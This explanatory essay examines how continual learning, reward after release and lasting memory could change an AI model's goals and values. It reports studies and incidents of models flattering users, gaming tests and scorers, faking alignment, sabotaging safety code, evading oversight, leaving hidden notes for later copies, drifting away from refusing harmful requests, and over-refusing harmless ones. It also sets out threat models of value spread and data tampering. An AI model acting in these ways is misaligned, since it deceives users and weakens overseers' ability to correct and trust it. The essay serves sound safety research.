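Sutton and Javed want Oak Lab to build an agent of this kind. Their programme follows the Alberta Plan, a 12-step research plan from 2022. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the second step, continual deep learning, may matter most because it makes the others possible. Continual learning lets an agent keep its model of the world up to date.

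The later steps are about abstractions, the larger units in which an agent thinks and plans. Sutton's example is flying from one city to another, which is a single step in a travel plan but involves many small movements. Javed mentions elite athletes, who invent their own terms for specific things they do. An Oak Lab agent would have to find such units in its own experience, learn what each one leads to, and use them to plan. It would also build its own simulator and correct it when a prediction failed.

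Sutton said he couldn't think of a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it, though he allowed that one might exist. DeepMind's MuZero seems to qualify, since it learned models of board games and Atari games and used them to choose its moves. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered itself, is harder to refute.

Continual backpropagation is the main part of this programme that already exists, and it has worked on image tasks and a simulated ant. At the time of the 2026 interview, Oak Lab was still hiring its first few people and reported no results from the full design. Javed expects the new methods to perform worse than existing ones at first, and thinks large laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that. He may be right, but if poor early results are expected, it is hard to tell from them whether the approach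 is promising or failing.

The founders' long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current hardware, because storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts by itself. Sutton assumes that efficiency will double every 18 months, which would multiply it by about 100 in ten years and cut a 2,000-watt system to 20 watts. Even then, they don't expect a single agent to learn everything. Many agents would share one design, and each would learn different things from its own experiences.

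## How would an ongoing reward signal change a model's goals?

If a language model keeps learning from reward after release, its behaviour will move towards whatever earns reward, whether or not anyone meant to encourage it. Cursor saw this on a small scale when its model Composer learned to avoid penalties by sending invalid tool calls. It is less clear whether such learning would change a model's goals as well as its habits, and whether people could correct a bad change in time. A goal here means an outcome that a system's plans keep leading to, even when circumstances change and its usual methods stop working.

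### Learning to flatter

Suppose a model can respond to a user's business plan with either flattery or candour, and at release it flatters 5% of the time. Users rate flattery 0.8 on average and candour 0.6. The model has one score for each kind of answer, and softmax turns the two scores into probabilities. The developer keeps training the model on these ratings with a learning rate of 1. On average, each update changes a score by:

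probability of that answer × (its rating − average rating)

At first the average rating is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.61. The score for flattery therefore rises by 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.61) = 0.0095, and the score for candour falls by 0.95 × (0.61 − 0.6) = 0.0095. This raises the probability of flattery only from 5% to 5.09%, but the updates add up:

| Updates | Model that keeps learning | Frozen model |
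|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 29 | 10% | 5% |
| 46 | 20% | 5% |
| 63 | 50% | 5% |
| 96 | 90% | 5% |

The change starts slowly because the model rarely flatters anyone at first, so few ratings reward flattery. The flattery rate takes 29 updates to double for the first time, but only 17 to rise from 20% to 50%. The frozen model's users like flattery just as much, but their ratings don't change the model.

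This can happen even if none of these users wants a flatterer, because enjoying one answer slightly more than the other is enough. The same rule can also undo the damage. If users instead rated the answers after trying out their plans, and the two answers' ratings swapped, about 61 more updates would take the model from 50% back to 5%. A model that keeps learning is therefore easier to spoil than a frozen one, but also easier to repair if better ratings arrive while the damage is still reversible.

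The model in this example might flatter people more often out of habit, without having acquired a goal of pleasing them or ever planning how to win their approval. Steven Byrnes argues that agents shaped mainly by reward would go beyond such habits.

### Conduct copied from people

Byrnes makes his case in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* and in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). It runs as follows:

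1. Today's language models get most of their competent behaviour by imitating human text.
2. When people in that text behave kindly, they usually aren't waiting for a chance to betray someone. A model that imitates them inherits this pattern, so its friendly conduct is real evidence about how it will behave elsewhere.
3. An agent shaped mainly by reward inherits nothing of the kind. It can learn what people want and how they react, but to the agent these are facts about its surroundings, as useful and as neutral as facts about the weather.
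4. Its motives therefore depend on its reward function and on how its learned critic generalizes to new situations.
5. Nobody has yet written a reward function that gives strong reason to expect a very capable agent to care about people. Without one, Byrnes expects the agent to cooperate when that serves its goals and to stop when it doesn't.

He adds that good behaviour in most situations would not guarantee good behaviour in the rest. If cooperation benefits an agent in 95% of cases, the agent can learn to cooperate in those cases without acquiring any reason to do so in the other 5%. Most people still cooperate in that 5%, which he attributes to innate rewards that make it feel good to fit in and follow norms.

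Byrnes uses made-up figures for a difficult proof to show how much imitation contributes. An untrained network might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained one with probability 0.1%, and a model trained on human feedback with probability 1%. RL on checkable problems might then raise this to 30%. On these figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

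Byrnes thinks even this limited amount of RL can make a model less trustworthy. Human feedback removes rude and incoherent answers, but raters can't distinguish a model that is reliably kind from one that is kind until it has a reason not to be. RL on checkable tasks rewards success however the model achieves it. Byrnes cites reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models. He accepts that better training could reduce this problem but doubts that it could eliminate it.

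The argument is strongest for agents that start with no human text, which are the kind Byrnes mainly has in mind. A language model that continued to learn from reward after release would be a mixed case, because it would start with behavior copied from people and reward would then change that behavior for as long as the model was in use. Byrnes's argument doesn't establish how fast the copied behavior would fade, which is an empirical question.

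### A wrong reward and a wrong estimate

Specification gaming means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. For example, an RL agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points because this scored higher than finishing the course. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests can replace them with a line that always reports success. Both agents do what earns reward, so the fault is in the reward function.

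Some of these faults arise because people write down how they expect to reach a goal instead of the goal itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix the two. Someone who wants to be healthy may reward an assistant for the number of steps she takes each day, because walking is usually good for her. If she sprains her ankle, the assistant still earns reward for her steps, even though walking now makes her health worse.

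Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward function is right. An agent that plans ahead has to choose a plan before it receives the reward, so it relies on its critic's estimate of that reward. Training fits these estimates to past rewards, but they can be wrong about plans unlike any the agent has tried.

Byrnes's clearest example is a person who refuses to try a highly addictive drug. Suppose the drug would give her a reward of 10, but her critic assigns a value of −8 to the plan of taking it, because she associates addiction with losing her job and friends. If she took the drug, the prediction error would be 10 − (−8) = 18, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate would rise to −6.2. Repeated use would raise it further. But she decides based on the critic's current estimate, so she never takes the drug and the estimate stays at −8. Some people go further and change what they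 find rewarding. For example, people addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids.

This is a success for the person, but a programmer who wrote the reward function would not see it as one, because the agent has acquired a value that contradicts the function and protected that value from correction. Knowing an agent's reward function is therefore not enough to predict what it will try to do.

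Continual learning removes much of this second problem. A frozen model can repeat a mistaken judgement indefinitely, whereas an agent that is still learning gets a reward after each action and adjusts its critic. Byrnes therefore thinks that researchers who are used to frozen language models worry about goal misgeneralization in many situations where it wouldn't matter. He makes exceptions for actions that nobody can reverse, such as the agent altering its own reward function or sending a copy of itself elsewhere, and for cases where the agent deliberately avoids an experience that would change its values, as with the drug.

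### Flattery, cheating and an interest in the scorer

The nearest real case to the flattery example is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The updated model was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

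OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that the company's tests before release missed the flattery. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in A/B tests liked it, and OpenAI released it. In the worked example, too, feedback comes only from people who enjoy the flattery.

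This shows that users' ratings can push a widely used model in a direction its developer doesn't want. It is weaker evidence that ratings change a model's goals, since a model can become more agreeable without planning to win anyone's approval.

Anthropic published an experiment in November 2025 that bears more directly on goals. Its researchers taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on real training tasks where they knew cheating would work. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It pretended to share its developers' aims, went along with malicious requests and tried to sabotage code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared.

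Both versions rewarded cheating, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human text what kind of character cheats, and that permission to cheat changed what cheating implied about its own character. If so, learning from human text can turn a narrow bad habit into a broad one, although a simple reading of Byrnes's argument might suggest that it always protects a model from the effects of RL. But the researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks with known flaws, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen by accident.

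In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automated scorer worked, not stealing the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way and were looking for another way to pass.

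An agent that investigates its scorer is treating the score as something to plan for, not just repeating a trick that once earned reward. However, the agents were told to pass a test, so their interest in the scorer could have come from those instructions or from earlier RL. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, and they relied heavily on other AI agents to read the records, which they list as a limitation.

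None of these systems learned continually. OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o before releasing it, Anthropic's model learned to cheat in a training experiment, and the agents in the Hugging Face case were being tested. The three cases show how reward and scoring can affect a language model, but not how years of reward during use would affect one.

### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) against the common description of RL as producing agents that want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded. For example, a person who was a reward optimizer would rather have the reward signal that pizza normally produces than the pizza.

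Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish, moving towards it and picking it up. If the robot wasn't thinking about the button, the press doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to make this clearer.

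If the robot later works out that it could get reward by pressing the button itself, it could also predict that doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of tidying up. If it already cares about tidying, that is a reason to leave the button alone. Turner compares this with people, who mostly don't arrange their lives around stimulating their own reward circuits.

Turner argues that training selects for everything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for seeking reward. He is answering a common objection, which is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward and so must eventually produce agents that aim for it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects as much as seeking reward. In the flattery example, high ratings come with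 praise, agreement and cheerful users. The model could end up disposed towards any of these, and the ratings don't determine which.

Turner limited the essay to policy-gradient methods without a model of the world, although he thought the main lessons applied more widely. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. An agent such as MuZero chooses between actions by predicting the reward each will bring. Seth Herd makes a similar point about people, who plan ahead at least for important decisions. Turner's argument therefore applies better to the RL now used to train language models than to the planning agents that Silver and Sutton propose.

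Turner now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model could come to optimize reward. He originally argued that an agent early in RL would not be thinking about reward, so training couldn't strengthen such thoughts. But a pretrained language model has already read a lot about reward and about AI systems that seek it, so it may have these thoughts from the start. He still expects that reward optimization won't arise spontaneously from ordinary RL, and he regards nearly all of the cheating seen so far as specification gaming.

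The distinction is hard to test. If a model writes that an answer will get a higher reward, it may be aiming for reward, using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what AI systems in its training text tend to say. The agents in the Hugging Face case were trying to get a passing score, but nobody offered them a choice between the score and something the score might bring.

Turner's argument is a good reason not to assume that every RL-trained agent will try to seize control of its own reward. But it gives developers little reassurance about flattery, since a model that has learned to seek agreement for its own sake flatters users as much as one that seeks high ratings. Byrnes also thinks that an agent's values can diverge from its reward, as the drug example shows. He concludes that its goals will be hard to predict, whereas Turner concludes that developers should use reward as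 a tool for building good habits of thought and stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximize.

### Letting users adjust the reward

Silver and Sutton propose a way to keep correcting the reward. Their reward function would be a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number. It would be trained on user satisfaction to learn which measurements to combine for each user's goal. They describe this as optimizing on two levels, with user feedback at the top level and measurements from the world at the lower level.

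Suppose that someone asks a health assistant to improve her fitness. At first the reward function gives equal weight to sleep and steps:

reward = 0.5 × sleep score + 0.5 × steps score

The assistant pushes her to walk before dawn, and she reports that she is exhausted. The upper level then changes the weights to 0.8 for sleep and 0.2 for steps, and the assistant learns to recommend more rest. A few of her reports have redirected a large amount of learning that is based on measurements, which is the advantage Silver and Sutton claim for the method.

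Silver and Sutton expect it to make agents safer in some respects. The agent could notice that its behaviour was causing concern or distress and change course, much as people revise the targets they set for each other when someone games them. In the standard thought experiment about an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, signs of human concern would alter the reward before the paperclips used up the Earth's resources. They also expect the slowness of physical experiments to act as a brake, because a drug trial takes time however clever the agent is. They acknowledge that none of this guarantees perfect alignment.

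Byrnes replies that an agent could game the measurements at both levels. An agent rewarded for recorded steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner, or spend five years gathering money and power in case they helped. If user feedback is added, a capable enough agent could game that too, by pressuring or manipulating the user into giving good feedback.

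Byrnes pictures the upper level as choosing weights for perhaps 100 measurements. If every possible combination would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, a clever method for choosing between them doesn't help. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that one could also see human feedback as the agent's single overall reward. Byrnes thinks this leaves the same problem, because the agent could still get more reward by controlling the feedback.

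He accepts that correcting rewards works today. Developers train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves and change the reward. He expects this approach to keep producing impressive and profitable systems for some time. But he thinks it would fail once an agent could plan well enough to anticipate correction and work around it, as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Such an agent might behave well until its developers could no longer switch it off.

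A commenter on the essay suggested that developers might have to solve specification gaming anyway to build extremely capable systems. Byrnes partly agreed. He expected companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model soon, because lying and cheating are easy enough to observe and penalise. He worries instead about agents that can avoid being observed.

The GPT-4o episode partly supports each side. People noticed the problem within days and OpenAI reversed it, the sort of correction Silver and Sutton describe. But the flattery was caused by user feedback, the signal they would use to control everything else. The correction came from people comparing the model's conduct with what they thought it should be, while the update's ratings remained favourable. A two-level system would need a way to collect that more considered judgement, and Silver and Sutton don't explain how in their sketch.

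### A critic as a place to aim

Herd looks for a solution in the critic. In his account of the brain, much of what people call their values consists of the critic's estimates. These start with innate rewards such as food, then extend through learning to things that have led to reward, and later to abstract ideas such as freedom. Read Montague, a neuroscientist, has argued that people can attach reward to almost any idea, and sees this as a human superpower.

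If one component evaluates an agent's plans, developers could try to read and adjust that component directly. Herd's thought experiment has these steps:

1. Developers build an agent with a separate critic and let it learn a good deal about the world, while they can still control it.
2. They prompt it to think about a concept such as human flourishing.
3. While the network's representation of that concept is active, they strengthen the connections from it to the critic, so that the critic gives it a very high value.
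4. From then on, the agent favours plans that it expects to lead to human flourishing, and this gradually trains its habits too.

This would spare developers from rewarding good behaviour and then guessing what the agent had learned from it. It would also show them how much the agent values whatever it is considering. Herd doesn't claim that it would solve alignment. Developers would still have to choose the right concept and find its representation, and he worries that the agent's values might shift afterwards.

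One commenter objected that a person's critic doesn't contain everything she values. Her reward circuits would respond strongly to heroin, but she refuses to try it because of a disposition learned in the part of the brain that selects actions. Someone who copied only the reward circuits would conclude that she wanted heroin. Herd agreed that habits matter, but answered that a person considering the drug also imagines withdrawal and ruin, and that the critic gives those outcomes very low values.

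Part of this disagreement is about words. The innate reward circuits are different from the learned critic, and a developer who edited the critic would be changing the learned estimates that make the person refuse. The commenter still has a point about habits. An agent acting from habit doesn't compare outcomes or consult its critic, so editing the critic would change those actions only slowly.

Another commenter doubted that a critic could safely learn to value anything, because a person rewarded for thinking about freedom could sit still and think about it all day. Herd replied that the brain probably learns to distinguish imagining something from bringing it about, and that physical needs limit daydreaming. Someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about meat will be hungry by evening, and the critic will learn from the mistake. An artificial agent might have no equivalent of hunger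 unless its designers supplied one.

The neuroscience behind the proposal is suggestive at best. Brain scans show that money and social rewards activate overlapping parts of the striatum, and dopamine neurons in monkeys respond to advance information about a drink even when the information can't change the outcome. Herd acknowledges that no one has directly recorded how the critic treats abstract ideas. The proposal could work in an artificial system even if his account of the brain is wrong, but it needs a critic that helps choose actions. Released language models usually have no separate critic, so developers would have to add one.

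### Rewarding approval and good motives

Byrnes is less pessimistic about reward design than some of his allies. Eliezer Yudkowsky often compares training an AI with human evolution, which favoured reproduction yet produced people who use contraception. Byrnes points out that evolution worked in two steps. It could shape innate drives only by their effects over generations, and those drives then shaped each person's goals. Programmers will be able to write the innate drives directly, so only the second step can go wrong.

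The obvious way to write a social drive is to train a network to distinguish examples of good and bad conduct, then use its score as the reward. RL from human feedback does something like this. Byrnes argues that it works there because the training changes the model only a little. With much stronger optimization, a language model finds odd outputs that the reward network rates highly, such as one word repeated over and over. He expects a more capable planner to find strategies that work in the real world and that the network wrongly scores as good.

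Somebody noticed every instance of bad conduct in the training examples, so the examples fit the rule "don't do bad things" and the rule "don't get caught doing bad things" equally well. An agent that follows the second rule gets at least as much reward, and Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn that rule.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a more cautious kind of approval reward called MONA. An overseer judges each step by how useful it looks for the future, and later results don't affect the reward for earlier steps. Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. In ordinary RL, weak tests earn more reward because the program can pass them more easily. Under MONA, the agent is rewarded for its tests only if the overseer thinks they are good, so it has no incentive to write weak tests to make the second step easier.

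However, an agent trained with MONA can't learn a long strategy whose value the overseer fails to see. Silver and Sutton want agents to discover such strategies. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that human-level AI will probably need long-term goals, though he regards this as bad news. MONA's limits might be acceptable for an office assistant, which rarely needs a plan that its manager can't follow.

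Approval from an overseer or a user still rewards only what somebody sees. Byrnes suspects that the human reward function also responds to what a person is thinking, and he calls such rewards "non-behaviorist". Most people will return a lost wallet when nobody is watching, and they would be ashamed to have thought seriously about keeping it. A non-behaviorist reward could favour someone who returns the wallet because she pictures the owner's relief over someone who returns it because he has noticed a camera, while a reward based on behaviour would treat them alike.

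He guesses that the genome specifies compassion and norm-following with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. Nobody knows what those lines are, and finding them is a main aim of his research. It isn't even settled which social rewards are innate. Herd thinks an innate reward for approval is likely but knows of no firm evidence for it. A child could also learn to value approval because it tends to come with food, warmth and company.

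Copying the human version might not be enough either. One of Herd's critics warned that a drive for approval can lead members of a group to reward each other for beliefs that have lost touch with reality, as happens in cults. An assistant that learns from a single user's approval could develop the same problem with that user.

In an artificial agent, a non-behaviorist reward would need a probe that reads the network's activations and estimates what the agent is considering, so that the reward function could use the estimate. In the wallet case, the probe would have to recognise concern for the owner in a network that had learned its own way of representing that concern and kept changing as it learned. Training would also favour any plan that set off the probe, including one that contained a thought about the owner's relief but aimed at something else.

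## How would lasting memory and updates change a model's values?

A model that keeps notes or updates its weights could come to act on different values even if nobody rewards the change. Herd made this case in April 2025 in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, arguing that new beliefs can change what an agent effectively pursues without changing its original values, because the agent relies on its beliefs about the world to apply those values.

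His main example is an agent that values being helpful, harmless and honest towards people. While thinking about something else, it concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and it saves that conclusion. Suppose this agent gives a value of −10 to harming a person, and it is deciding whether to delete an idle AI assistant, which would save its employer money that the agent values at 4. As long as it thinks no AI system is a person, deletion has a value of 4. If the saved note makes it 50% confident that the assistant is a person, the value of deletion drops to 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −1, so the agent leaves the assistant alone, even though the value it gives to harming a person is still −10.

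Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals, or one who discovers that lying gets results. Most new beliefs would only make an agent better at its job. But he doubts that developers can neatly separate those from beliefs that change its alignment, because a conclusion is hardly worth saving if it wouldn't affect what the agent does.

When Herd wrote, the evidence was mostly anecdotal, such as ChatGPT conversations in which the model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. He called for experiments, and Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran one in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models about moral dilemmas, safety and politics, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked the same questions again. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5's stated beliefs had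 shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. Reading long texts from the opposing political side shifted 27.2% of Grok 4's answers. The models' actions also shifted, though not always as much as their answers.

These shifts happened within one context, so the experiment doesn't show that they would last. The team also chose debate topics on which models from different companies often disagree, and changing one's mind after a good argument isn't necessarily a fault.

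In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested long-term memory directly. They gave eight models stored notes about a user's personality, such as impatience or a dislike of spending money, and then set them tasks where these traits were irrelevant. For example, a note about thrift might lead an agent to keep too few backups of a company's records. The agents chose worse settings in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% when the notes were neutral. A stored belief can therefore affect unrelated decisions, even if the belief isn't about values.

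*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways a model's goals and values could change after release: training on the job, reflection, and spread from one copy of the model to another. According to the essay, all three are much more dangerous if changes can build up without limit in a form that people can't read.

### Training on the job

Before release, a company can remove training tasks that reward misconduct and mix in enough examples of good conduct. A model that learns from its work after release trains on whatever tasks its users give it. In effect, it goes through another stage of post-training aimed only at doing the job well.

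The essay compares this to people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or better at manipulation when they work in sales. Its AI example is the OpenClaw agent that learned to hide its part in a student's homework.

But a job can make a model less safe without rewarding anything bad. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained several models on 60,000 samples of educational chemistry text. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded about 2% of the time before this training and 20% to 60% of the time after it. With 3,000 safety examples from the models' original training mixed in, the rate stayed at about 2%. This looks like ordinary catastrophic forgetting, with replay as the remedy.

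Some harmless training examples weaken a model's safety training more than others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that the most damaging were those that called for the biggest changes to the weights. Training on them pushed models back towards their pretrained behaviour. Leaving them out preserved much more of the safety training, and the models still learned the new tasks.

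Models that choose their own practice have the same problem. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested several, including Absolute Zero models, and all became gradually less safe over 200 training steps. Another agent, which had learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

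A later round of safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. But that model began as a base model, so it is a poor guide to models that companies have carefully trained to refuse.

### Notes from harmless work

An agent's own notes can weaken its refusals without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work on software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it had used. They then asked it for harmful code. Without the notes it refused 99.4% of these requests, and with them it refused 54.4%. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. (The remaining quarter of its attempts with the notes were neither refusals nor successes.)

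The notes also made the prompt longer, which could itself have affected the agent. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, separated the two effects. Their agents built up notes from harmless web tasks only, and then received harmful ones. In a control condition, the team replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how often the agents carried out the harmful tasks:

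| Model | Before any notes | With notes | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes therefore explains most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to notes from successful work, which describe how to get things done but never when to stop. Harmless instructions for lighting a stove, for example, can help the agent comply when somebody asks it to start a fire. Retrieving more notes at a time made the agents less safe, and safety was still declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

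Part of this decline occurred because the agent became more competent. In a household simulation, 18% to 39% of the new failures, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the notes had corrected the format of the agent's answers. In those cases, the agent had previously been safe partly because formatting errors kept it from completing the harmful task.

Storing records of refusals as well as successes prevented much of the decline, but the agents then refused more harmless requests.

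A single event can also change an agent abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings, a form of specification gaming learned through its notes. In a set of similar cases, telling agents to treat their memories as references, not rules, reduced unsafe choices from 71.8% to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the misleading histories for those cases, so the percentages measure how vulnerable the agents were, not how often such histories arise.

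Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a small Qwen3 model to use a programming tool for mathematics. They then gave it easy problems that it could solve without the tool and kept a record of the results in its context. After five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%. The result is evidence that recent experience can outweigh a trained habit. It is weaker evidence of a loss of alignment, which is how the team regard it, because using a tool is hardly a value.

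These experiments are strong evidence that learning from ordinary work can make a model less likely to refuse requests, whether it stores what it learns in its weights or in notes. They are much weaker evidence that such learning gives a model new goals. An agent that has become too willing to follow instructions is still doing what somebody asks, and none of these agents set out to cause harm unprompted.

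### Reflection that simplifies values

An agent might also change its values by thinking about them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses the term "value systematization" for when an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. His main example is a person who starts with common-sense morality and becomes a utilitarian. She used to value honesty, fairness and kindness separately, and now values them mainly because they tend to increase welfare.

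Suppose an assistant values both honesty and kindness, and a user asks whether his late father's poems are any good. They aren't, but the assistant decides that honesty matters only because it usually helps people. It praises the poems and saves this principle as a note. A month later, a patient asks about a frightening test result, and the assistant follows the note and tells her there is nothing to worry about. It still values kindness for its own sake, but it now treats honesty as a rule of thumb.

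Without lasting memory, this conclusion would have disappeared at the end of the first conversation. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that reflection will matter far more once agents can save its results, and gives several reasons to expect it:

- An agent has to ask whether its subgoals are worth pursuing, and it could extend the same question to its main goals.
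- Its values sometimes conflict, and it may settle the conflict by ranking one above the others.
- Some developers encourage reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for instance, hopes that the model will examine its core values and come to endorse them.
- New situations will arise in which people have no clear preferences for the agent to follow.
- A new picture of the world can undermine an old value. An agent that cares about conscious beings might conclude that consciousness, as people usually understand it, doesn't exist. It could keep its concern, attach it to something else or lose it.

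According to the essay, other researchers disagree about how likely such reflection is. An agent can get better at a task without considering whether the task is worthwhile, and developers may deliberately build agents that don't question their instructions.

Herd thinks a reflecting agent's values might eventually settle, which he calls value crystallization. The agent would keep removing inconsistencies until further reflection changed nothing. He doesn't predict whether the result would be good or bad. The end point might follow from the agent's starting values, in which case researchers could try to predict it. It might also depend on the order in which the agent met particular problems. Two copies of the assistant could then settle on different values because only one had read the poems.

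The only support for this route is arguments and comparisons with human philosophers. Geng and colleagues showed that discussion can change a model's answers to moral questions, but the discussion was with another model, and they did not test whether a few values had replaced many. To test this more directly, researchers could give an agent with memory a long series of conflicts between its values, then check whether a few principles predicted its later decisions better than they predicted its earlier ones.

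### Spread between copies

Companies run many copies of the same model, and the copies may share what they learn. Claude agents on one project can already share a CLAUDE.md file. A company could also give all copies one memory bank, or train the shared weights on what each copy has done. An unusual value in one copy could then spread to the rest.

In May 2025, Alex Mallen argued in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that some values would spread through shared memory more easily than others. A copy that wants long-term influence over the world has a reason to make later copies want the same thing, because they can continue its work, while a copy with a passing preference for short sentences has no reason to care what later copies prefer. Shared memory would therefore tend to fill up with values that give copies a reason to pass them on,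 and Mallen considers many of these values dangerous.

In his example, a few copies of a model object to how their developer treats AI systems. Most do nothing important, but occasionally one writes a prominent note in a memory bank that people can't read. Later copies take up the concern and add to it, until it is strong enough that they secretly tamper with the data used to train future models. Tests before release would have found little, since the objection was rare and weak at the time.

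A copy that is motivated to spread a value may not succeed. Suppose that ten copies hold an influence-seeking value, and each passes it on to an average of 1.2 copies in the next generation. After ten generations, about 62 copies will hold it (10 × 1.2¹⁰). If the average is 0.8 instead, about one will. Mallen gives a reason to expect influence-seeking copies to try harder than others to spread their values, but their success also depends on how later copies respond to what they read.

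Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested that response in 20 scenarios. Each had two sessions:

1. A prompt gave the first agent a bad goal that it had no means of carrying out yet. The agent could write to a lasting memory.
2. A second agent, with an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task, received that memory and had the means to carry out the goal.

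In one scenario, an agent believed that a team's wiki folder was a security risk but couldn't delete it, so the agent left a note. A second agent was only supposed to save some changes to the team's code, but it read the note and deleted the team's only copy of the instructions for running its systems.

When the first prompt stated the goal outright, the second agent carried it out in 58% of runs. When the prompt described only what the first agent cared about, the figure was 18%, ranging from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the first agent had an ordinary prompt too, it never happened. (These rates cover ten models, because a provider's filter blocked most of the tests on an eleventh.)

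Notes could also remain effective when the team inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent and the second. Of the eight combinations of model and scenario in which the memory grew substantially, five had notes that stayed almost fully effective. In the other three, which had the most harmful goals, the notes lost their effect. In one of those three, an agent found an instruction to copy the model's weights to an outside computer and added a warning that the instruction was malicious. Later agents followed the warning.

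This is good evidence that an ordinary agent will often act on a bad goal it finds in its memory. It does not show how often that would happen in normal use, because Das and colleagues used an automated search to find prompts that produced the behaviour. They also did not compare influence-seeking values with others, so Mallen's specific claim has not been tested directly. Plainly harmful goals, some of which involved seeking power or escaping oversight, spread less often than goals that were merely unwanted, such as rewording a user's email without telling her. But the two groups differed in too many other ways for this result to settle Mallen's claim.

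Mallen wrote that he knew of no clear real example. Das and colleagues list some later incidents and one from the same month. An early version of Claude left hidden notes for future copies of itself. OpenAI models wrote unauthorised instructions, including instructions to hide mistakes, into the summaries they made when their context filled up. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents in separate test runs used a package registry as a message board, and later agents built on what they found there. Models do pass instructions to other copies and to their own later sessions, but this is still far from a lasting value taking hold across a whole deployment.

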